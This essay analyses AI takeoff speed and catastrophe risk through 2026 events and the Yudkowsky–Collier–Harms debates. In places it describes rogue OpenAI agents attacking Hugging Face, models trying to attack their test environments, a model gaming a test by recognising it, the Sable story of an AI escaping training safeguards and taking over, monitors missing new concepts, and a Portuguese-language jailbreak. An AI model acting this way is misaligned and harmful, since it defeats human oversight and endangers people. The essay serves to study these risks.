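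Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain capability use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

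OpenAI appears to have completed one repair cycle. It used the hardest tasks from the July evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned problem. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of trials, while the newer Astra never did. OpenAI published this about six weeks after the alarm, so a cycle can be much shorter than the six months in the toy example. But Astra's better behaviour also came from long-running alignment work, and everyone knew about this fault by then. A model that recognised the test might also pass it without being any safer.

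*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that by 10 August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed security incidents involving their AI systems. So the US government had several warnings, but it moved more slowly than OpenAI did. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Two days is little time to write a bill, so work on it had probably started before the disclosure.

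Senators were discussing a bipartisan safety bill in September. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reports that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motivation. By the end of the month, the negotiations had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The White House chose cooperation over regulation. On 29 September it announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The task force behind this began work in October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It agreed on the first deadlines with them on 3 December, although the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task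 Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Six companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Congress has yet to pass a law on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills as of 4 December. The one they consider strongest would let the government order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed it that day, they would not have applied until mid-2028.

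This record gives premise 2 some support. OpenAI changed its practices within weeks, but the first outside auditors are due more than five months after the incident, and binding rules are even further off. A three-month takeoff that began with the break-in would have ended before any auditor arrived. A five-year takeoff would leave time even for the 18-month delay, provided that Congress eventually passed something. It may well not, and the extra years would then do much less good.

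Outsiders may also fail to see the warnings. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff at both have debated keeping future models for internal use only. If the companies did this, progress could be steady inside them and look sudden to everyone else. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and an internal model drove the attack on Hugging Face. The attack became public because it affected another company, which disclosed it four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the public might never have learned what they did.

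After disclosing its role, OpenAI took another five weeks to publish a full technical report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that the company still had not revealed everything. California and New York passed laws on advanced AI in 2025, but Chan and colleagues judge that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what companies must report. A slow takeoff gives governments and outside researchers more time to respond, but they can use that time only if they know what is happening.

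### Small steps and clear thresholds

Gradual progress may also make people less careful. Each model is only a little stronger than the last one, which did no great harm, so there is never an obvious moment to stop. Meanwhile, businesses and governments come to depend on AI, which makes stopping harder. If a company takes twenty steps, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 33%. Its managers might take all twenty even if they would refuse a single step that carried the same total risk.

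A sudden danger with a clear threshold might get closer attention. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Before CERN started up the Large Hadron Collider, it had scientists review whether the collisions could destroy the Earth. In each case, someone had to answer the question by a particular moment. But the scientists concluded that the danger was negligible, so neither case shows that a worrying answer would have stopped the project.

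OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 offers some evidence that thresholds can work. Its safety policy defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and the company had promised to pause development of any model that reached it. On 7 August, after only a few days of new test results, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI cited both Astra and the break-in as reasons for pausing training, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The threshold prompted a response within days, whereas the warning signs in May had gone without an adequate response for weeks. But the break-in had already alarmed the company by August, so it is hard to say how much the threshold would have achieved on its own.

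A threshold helps only if people can recognise it before they cross it. OpenAI could recognise its threshold because it had defined the level beforehand and had tests to measure it. A discontinuity that nobody predicted would come without that warning, and an AI might pass the dangerous point during a single training run. The benefit of a clear limit doesn't require a fast takeoff, since companies and governments can also set thresholds for a slow one, and they would have more time to improve the tests.

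## Does the case for catastrophe depend on a fast takeoff?

Premise 2 fails if slow takeoffs are nearly as deadly as fast ones, and some of the people who did most to spread the fear of fast takeoffs now think this is the case. In their September 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any superintelligence made with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. Reviewers soon disagreed about whether that conclusion depends on a fast takeoff.

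The book keeps Yudkowsky's older claims that an AI could have almost any goal and would seek power whatever its goal was. It applies them to modern AIs, which are grown through training instead of designed part by part, so developers can't choose what an AI ends up wanting. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with a story about an AI called Sable, which its developers leave to think for sixteen hours overnight. During the run, Sable works out how to make itself more capable and how to get around the training that had kept it from escaping, and within months it has taken over the world.

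### Collier's objection

Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, worries about superintelligence herself, but she gave the book a harsh review, *More Was Possible* (2025). She singled out the claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She argued that having a single attempt is a reason for despair only if today's AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them teaches people nothing about it. She thought that continuous progress would give people more than one shot, even if it were fairly fast.

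So although Collier wrote about "fast takeoff", her objection is more about surprise than duration. It would apply even to the five companies' seven-month takeoff, because that takeoff is continuous. She complained that Yudkowsky and Soares give fast takeoff two sentences in their introduction and never defend it. She wrote that AI progress had been quick but had followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it had already spent years there.

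Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review by saying that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier still found it very hard to believe that, without some radical discontinuity, doom was certain or every attempt to prevent it had to fail.

### One attempt, however slow the approach

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but that catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI improves relatively slowly. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the Sable story to make this point. The AI in the story, Sable, can't improve itself very much, and it becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs instead of one, so their argument doesn't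 require a single project to pull ahead either.

Harms's main argument is about the "it" in the book's title, a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. However gradually AI improves, some system will be the first with that capability, and if it is misaligned, nobody will get to try again. People may have failed many times with weaker systems by then, and Harms agrees that they would learn something from those failures. But they would have been working on a related and probably easier problem. Even a failed takeover attempt by a weaker AI would give its developers no experience with one that could succeed.

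Weaker systems might also behave differently because an AI that can't take over the world gains little by plotting to do so. The first AI to invest heavily in plotting might therefore be the first one strong enough to succeed. Extra repair cycles are useless against this kind of hidden fault. Harms says it is hard to tell whether AIs will behave this way, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

Harms compares the situation to an asteroid detected so late that people have only one chance to deflect it. If they miss, everyone dies, however much they have learned from earlier space missions. The comparison is weaker than Harms needs, because people get only one chance for lack of time. With thirty years' notice, they could send a mission, watch it fail and send a better one. A reader made a similar point in 2026 and suggested a different case, in which people build a shield close to the Earth.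 They can't find out whether the shield holds until the asteroid hits it, so they get one attempt even if they finish building it decades early. An AI that could take over the world is closer to the shield case, if Harms is right that no safe test can reproduce the real situation.

The reader was commenting on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), which gives his fullest account of the single attempt. One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander. In 1982, after it had worked on Mars for six years, engineers on Earth sent it new software to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Yudkowsky thinks plans to correct a superintelligence after launch have the same weakness, because a mistake can disable the means of fixing mistakes.

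Yudkowsky also treats having only one attempt as a separate problem from speed, which he lists as a further difficulty. In 1940, the German army took time to get through the Ardennes forests, but France still lost the war before it could rebuild its defences. A faster invasion would have left France even less time to react. Yudkowsky argues that any theory of how to survive a superintelligence has to come from experiments that people can survive, which means experiments on AIs that know they can't win. He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by first lending them ten dollars.

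Having only one critical try makes failure permanent, but the odds of failure depend on how hard the problem is and how well people have prepared for it. As one commenter pointed out, Germany also had only one chance to win that campaign, and it won. An AI trying to take over might get only one chance too.

### Collier's narrower claim

In the comments under Harms's essay, Collier agreed that she had been careless in treating an intelligence explosion as essential to the book. She now claimed only that the story needs a fairly radical discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it. She objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt to show that nothing anyone now plans to do can work, but would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high. In her view, gradual progress gives a strong reason to think people might be fine, though it doesn't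 guarantee it.

Collier also objected that Harms's definition assumes an ability to take over the world, which a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't necessarily have. A takeover would involve problems that intelligence alone might not solve. For example, the AI might need to engineer organisms, which biologists had told her would take many rounds of slow laboratory experiments. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't overpower humanity by themselves. The outcome in that range would depend on how people respond, with the help of other AIs.

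This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the critical try arrives with the first superhuman AI. It doesn't show that the critical try never arrives, since AIs could improve past that range. But the upper end of the range, the ability an AI needs to take over, depends on the defences it faces. If people use the time to strengthen those defences, they can postpone the critical try, perhaps indefinitely, and a longer takeoff gives them more time to do so.

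Much of the remaining discussion was about whether Sable is a discontinuous leap. Collier thought so, because Sable suddenly finds a way to improve itself during training, which no earlier AI in the story could do. Another commenter disagreed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AIs had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, and the technical advances behind Sable are about as large as those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Sable is just the first one clever enough to carry out such a plan. Collier asked why, in that case, the lessons from its predecessors wouldn't help to contain it.

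The commenter answered that safeguards can break when an AI starts to think differently. In the book's real example, developers trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. The alarms in the story fail in a similar way when Sable develops new concepts that its monitors don't recognise. But the Portuguese example supports both sides. A small change defeated the safeguard, but users discovered this on a system too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the developers could fix it.

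A later reply, apparently from Harms, conceded that the book doesn't prove doom is certain. The writer thought it might be easy to predict that a godlike, misaligned AI would crush humanity, but nobody can know exactly how good alignment research will be when someone first builds one. The two sides therefore disagree less than their essays suggest. Both think superintelligence would be very dangerous and that experience with weaker AIs helps, but they disagree about how much it helps, and so about how much a slow takeoff would reduce the danger.

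### Could people lose control with no critical try?

Matthew Barnett went further than Collier and denied that there would be any decisive "it" to build. He co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the AI company Mechanize's reply to people who say its work will destroy the world. In a comment under Harms's essay, he argued that without a sudden, local takeoff, control would pass to AIs gradually, through successive waves of new systems. No single release would have to be perfect, because developers could see what went wrong with one system and correct it in the next, as they already do with chatbots.

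Barnett compared this to genetic engineering. If people kept improving the technology, engineered humans would eventually be smarter, stronger and healthier than everyone else, but nobody could name the day someone created "the superhuman". Each generation of engineered humans would take on more responsibility in companies and governments and own more of the world's wealth. Barnett accepted that they would at some point be able to seize power by force if they worked together, but he thought they were more likely to acquire power through ordinary economic and political life.

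Another commenter pointed out that a try is critical because control would be lost permanently, not because of the AI's level of intelligence. Someone who expects checks and balances to hold even against superintelligences can deny that there will be such a try, as Barnett does. Or they can accept that it will come but expect people to be ready, because earlier AIs will have done much of the research and institutions will have had time to adapt.

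A third commenter answered Barnett that people might lose the ability to change course long before any AI visibly takes over. The commenter's example was the stock market. Five years earlier, little of its value had depended on AI investment, but by 2025 people were citing the economic cost as a reason not to stop AI development. People get no warning when such a dependence becomes too great to reverse. Someone else added that it isn't enough for some of the AIs to be safe, because if safety makes an AI slower or more expensive, less safe competitors could end up with most of the influence.

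These replies describe another way people could lose control, which could happen in a slow takeoff and might even be more likely there. They don't show that there will be a critical try. Even if Barnett is right that no single system decides the outcome, people could still lose control this way.

Barnett's gradual world may also contain a critical try, if the term covers groups of AIs. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who discussed Yudkowsky's essay in 2026, suggested several candidates for the first critical try, including the first time that AIs could take over if they all conspired against people. Barnett's world would reach that point too, even if nobody launched anything special that day, since he grants that the systems could eventually win by force. People would be safe if the AIs had different aims and didn't conspire, or if years of corrections had already made them trustworthy. The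 Hugging Face break-in gives some reason to doubt that separate AIs will keep acting independently.

### How prepared people would be

People in this debate often confuse whether there will be a critical try with how prepared people will be when it comes. In 2022, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but complained that Yudkowsky sometimes treated this as though nobody could learn anything from earlier experiments. Yudkowsky rejects that reading in his 2026 essay. He thinks people can learn from weaker AIs but won't learn enough. Greenblatt replied that the dispute is then about how much of what people learn carries over, and the historical examples can't settle that.

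Takeoff speed has little to do with whether a critical try exists, but it directly affects preparation. According to Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, how much early work helps depends on how long people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use that time, and how closely those AIs resemble the stronger ones. A fast takeoff shortens the time and, if it involves large jumps between models, also reduces the resemblance.

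Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the fullest case that preparation could change the outcome. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he had a good deal of sympathy for the careful version of the book's claim, that a superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But he argued that the world will have changed by the time anyone builds one. More powerful AIs than today's may have been available for years, and researchers will have much more experience of AIs doing harmful things that nobody intended. To defend the claim in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that these changes make no difference. Shlegeris thinks they barely argue for this assumption, and he disagrees with it.

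His objection is much stronger against a slow takeoff than a fast one. If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in three months, the laboratories, laws and safety methods would barely change in that time, whereas almost all of them could change over ten years. One of his readers compared having AIs do the alignment research to going from alchemy to a successful moon landing, on the first try, in about three years, and thought the plan "only moderately crazy". Doing it in three months would be much harder, even with AIs working far faster than people.

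The philosopher William MacAskill made a related criticism in his review. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares skip the period between current models and a very strong superintelligence, when AIs could do vast amounts of safety work. In his view, people would first have to align or control an AI slightly below human level. They could then use it to help with an AI at human level, and use both to help with the next one. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, replied that the book's position is that current work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it would be insufficient, especially with the help of AIs close to human level.

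MacAskill puts the chance of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, depending on the definition. He thinks that once AI fully automates AI research, a year will probably bring as much progress as three to five years do now. Some researchers who are more worried than he is expect ten or more years' worth, and he says this might explain much of why they are more worried. So MacAskill's optimism depends partly on his forecast of the speed, as we would expect if premise 2 is true.

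More time helps only if the earlier steps reveal the danger. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, wouldn't make the full-sized test safe unless the smaller explosions gave some sign of what the larger one would do. The Hugging Face break-in was such a sign, from AIs nowhere near able to take over the world, and OpenAI's repair appears to have worked on its next model. That is better evidence for the gradualists than anything available when Collier wrote her review, but the agents made little lasting effort to conceal the fault, so it can't show how an AI would behave if it were waiting for a better opportunity.

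Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats "first" and "critical" in the phrase "first critical try" as matters of degree. An attempt is less of a first try if developers have run realistic tests under similar conditions, and less critical if monitoring and other safeguards would contain a failure. He expects several such attempts during an intelligence explosion, because each generation of AIs will help build the next and one bad generation could compromise later ones. He guesses that people would have about a two-thirds chance of getting through a single attempt if nothing else made the problem harder. At those odds, the chance of getting through two independent attempts is four ninths, so failure is more likely than success.

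A slower takeoff wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of attempts, but it would leave more time to prepare for each one, though companies might not take it. Kokotajlo doubted that any company would pause for a year just before an intelligence explosion, but thought they might pause for a month. Three months later, OpenAI paused for two weeks. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies race through the explosion on their current plans, and lower overall because governments may step in. Competition accounts for much of his pessimism, and it could undo some of the benefit of a slow takeoff.

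### What MIRI's view does to premise 3

If slow takeoffs are very dangerous, fast ones can be only so much more dangerous, because no risk can exceed 100%. Harms says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if progress is slow. If that means a risk of at least 50%, a fast takeoff can be at most twice as dangerous. The table shows how likely fast takeoffs would have to be to carry more than half of the total risk. It assumes that every fast takeoff ends in catastrophe, which is the assumption most favourable to premise 3.

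| Risk of catastrophe in a slow takeoff | How many times as dangerous a fast takeoff can be | How likely a fast takeoff must be for premise 3 to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | more than 9% |
| 25% | 4 | more than 20% |
| 50% | 2 | more than 33% |
| 90% | 1.1 | more than 47% |
| 100% | 1 | more than 50% |

Someone who shares MIRI's present view can still accept premise 3, but only if they think fast takeoffs are fairly likely. If the risk from a slow takeoff is 90%, fast takeoffs would have to be almost as likely as slow ones to carry most of the risk. They would then carry most of it because they are likely, and the extra danger of speed would contribute almost nothing. Yudkowsky may well hold this combination of views, since he has long expected an intelligence explosion. But this combination doesn't support the harder version of the argument, in which fast takeoffs are unlikely but so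 much more dangerous that they still carry most of the risk.

For that version, someone who thinks slow takeoffs are four times as likely as fast ones has to put the risk in a slow takeoff below 25%. MacAskill's estimate of the overall risk is low enough to be consistent with that, and Shlegeris gives a reason why slow takeoffs might be that much safer. So on whether speed makes a large difference, the book's critics support premise 2 better than Yudkowsky and Soares do. The policy Yudkowsky and Soares recommend also does little to single out fast takeoffs. Whatever the takeoff speed, they want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024.

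## How likely is a fast takeoff?

Premise 1 requires only that a fast takeoff is likely enough to matter. When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in 2021, they relied mostly on analogies, because AI did little AI research at the time. AI now does a good deal of that research, and people have measured how much faster the work is going. Most of these measurements come from a few companies, which publish only part of what they know.

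### The 2021 exchange

Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in a debate with Yudkowsky, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He reasoned that anyone who can build an impressive machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a year earlier, and that people would have found uses for it. He therefore expected AI to have smaller effects before large ones, much as ships, computers and chess programs improved along fairly smooth curves.

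Yudkowsky replied with examples of inventions that had no useful forerunner. No currency launched the year before Bitcoin had most of its ideas and a tenth of its trade, and the Wright brothers did not enlarge a plane that could almost fly. His main example was again the human brain. The step from monkey to chimp and the step from chimp to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to nuclear weapons. Christiano thought evolution had not made this improvement sooner because it wasn't selecting chimps for their ability to do science. AI companies do select for usefulness, so he expected them to make any easy improvement before it could cause a leap.

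They also disagreed about recursive self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order but thought the gap might be a month, or even an hour. He again used the analogy of a nuclear reactor, where going from 0.999 to 1.001 new neutrons for each old one turns a dying reaction into a growing one.

So far, events have gone more the way Christiano expected. In 2021 the obvious example of mediocre help was Codex, a model that wrote code for programmers. It took five years of improvement to get from Codex to the systems that now write most of the code at leading AI companies. Progress has accelerated, but without a sudden leap. Chan and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Christiano also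 predicted that heavy investment would fill in the gaps that make progress jumpy, and AI companies are now spending more, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

The two men struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, since both expected steady growth until near the end. They eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky giving slightly higher odds of a win by the middle of the decade. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Progress in mathematics was quick but fairly continuous, since a DeepMind system had come within a point of gold the year before.

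Yudkowsky's side has a better record on what people can't predict from smooth curves. In the discussion afterwards, Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-3's score on a standard test of predicting text was close to the earlier trend. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could have predicted from the score which new tasks the model would be able to do. Similarly, a forecaster can extend today's curves to 2028 without knowing at which point on them an AI could replace its own developers.

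There has also been little warning in world output, as Yudkowsky expected. Output has not come close to doubling in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled the economy within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test, even if every step in the laboratories had been gradual.

Christiano, the best-known gradualist, has also changed his forecast. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now thinks AI is on pace for very rapid progress very soon, and that AIs might take over within six to twelve months. He still expects progress to be continuous, but he has come to fear a short takeoff.

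### How a feedback loop grows

Whether a loop dies out or runs away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. The usual model adapts an equation that economists use for the growth of knowledge:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful AI work a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. The constant *k* covers everything assumed to be fixed, chiefly the amount of hardware. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among many workers. Doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress if λ were 1, but raises it by only about half if λ is 0.6, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas run out. The larger it is, the more each gain in efficiency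 makes the next one harder to find.

The model assumes that AIs do all the research. More efficient software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, so a rise in *A* also enlarges the workforce. That is why λ raises the exponent while β lowers it.

The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, the two cancel out and efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also equals 1 at the threshold but generally differs from the ratio elsewhere. Here *r* always means the ratio.

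Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Then *r* is 1.5, above the threshold of 1. Each doubling of efficiency speeds up growth by a factor of 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 15%, so the next doubling takes 87% as long. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold gain (about ten doublings) takes around 35 months, compared with 60 without any acceleration. So a takeoff can last years even when *r* is above 1. The table shows other cases, all with a first doubling of six months.

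| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 115% | 121 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 60 months |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 93% | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 87% | 35 months |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 66% | 17 months |

Two of these cases have the same *r* but different speeds. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and their difference determines how sharply. Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, so the thousandfold gain is only an example.

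The first doubling could also be much shorter than six months. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. An AI agent uses roughly half a million tokens to do a person's daily work. OpenAI's computers could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers if the AIs were as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

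If a company's research workforce grew a thousandfold overnight and λ was 0.6, the model implies that research would go 63 times as fast, and a doubling that used to take six months would take three days. The equation may well fail for such a large jump, since economists have checked it only against growth of a few percent a year. But it shows that the initial jump in labour could make a takeoff short, even if research accelerated little afterwards.

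Taken literally, the equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite within a finite time whenever *r* is above 1. In the example with λ at 0.6, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 46 months. A graph of efficiency would rise towards a vertical line at that point, called a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous, whereas an AI actually has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If it is always at least a month, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still outpace any exponential, but it can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough.

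A toy example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets this condition. In it, AIs take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Ord doubts that real generation times could keep shrinking like this. A better way of training a model takes months to design, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools account for only a small part of its capability, so he expects such gains to run out quickly.

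Ord finds it more plausible that progress speeds up as AIs take over from people, settles into a much faster but steady exponential, and eventually levels off. This counts against the kind of foom in which an AI goes from human level to almost unlimited ability within hours. But it barely weakens premise 1, because a six-month takeoff doesn't need a vertical asymptote. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year.

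### Estimates of the returns to research

Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the average values held after AIs had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

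This is the most direct evidence that an explosion is possible, but it is shaky. In two of the three areas, the range that Ho and Whitfill consider 90% likely to contain the true value includes numbers below 1. The widest range runs from 0.38 to 2.71. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which can leave out people in neighbouring fields or include people who contributed little. They warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize".

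The estimates may also attribute to researchers some gains that came from better hardware. Computing power grew enormously over the same period, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge could make *r* look too high, and some software ideas pay off only in very large models. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. If *r* stays the same but λ is 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of a year and a half, and a lower *r* would lengthen it further.

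Other errors could make *r* look too low. The estimates mostly leave out improvements that developers make after an AI system's main training, such as better ways of using tools. The model also treats a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, but one brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

Better measurements would help, but Ord argues that they can't show by themselves whether growth will explode. That depends on the whole course of development, and measurements cover only the part that has already happened. The returns must fall below 1 at some point because AI will run into physical limits. Nobody knows where that point is, and a takeoff could stop early if it is close to today's systems.

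### Compute and other limits

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the amount of hardware stays fixed, a huge AI workforce might spend most of its time waiting for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether more careful thought can replace experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the version where researchers could keep learning from experiments of the same size, cognitive labor was a good substitute for compute. When experiments instead had to grow along with the largest models, it was a poor substitute, and software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Small experiments can mislead people about large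 models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments and may get better at it.

A fast takeoff might be possible even if AI labour is a poor substitute for compute. Economists often combine labour *L* and compute *C* in the formula (½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*C*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where a negative ρ (rho) means that a shortage of one limits the usefulness of the other. If both start at 1 and only labour grows, output can't exceed 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>. With ρ at −0.2, the limit is 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar figure, about 30, for how many times faster software progress could be with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs. At that pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days. With ρ at −1, the limit is only 2, and a fast takeoff driven by software would be very hard to achieve.

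Training time is another constraint, because the largest runs can take three months or more. If every new generation needed a full run, a six-month takeoff would allow at most two generations. Developers can partly avoid this limit by improving a model after its main training or by finding ways to train the next one with less computation.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace after 2028. AIs can instead learn from their own attempts at tasks with checkable answers. This works better for AI research, where an agent can try a change and measure the result, than for biology, where cells take time to grow. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If a tenth of the work had to go at human speed, research as a whole could never go more than ten times as fast.

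These limits make a takeoff of days or weeks implausible, because it would need enormous gains from existing hardware and data, and perhaps from an existing model. They are much weaker evidence against a takeoff of eight or ten months.

### Measurements inside the laboratories

The best evidence about the present pace of AI progress comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic. They reviewed internal results for released and unreleased models and figures on staff and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*; Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential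 RSI in 2027*). They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026).

The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent the messier parts of research. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

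If the pace of progress really has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If each used to contribute half and AI speeds up only the software half, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If these are equally important, tripling its pace without extra experiments takes nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

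Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside. That is worth more than hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. If software progress has sped up even threefold, it has already passed the limit that a ρ of −1 implies, so compute can't be that severe a constraint. But the threefold figure depends on METR's uncertain estimate and on Cotra's assumptions.

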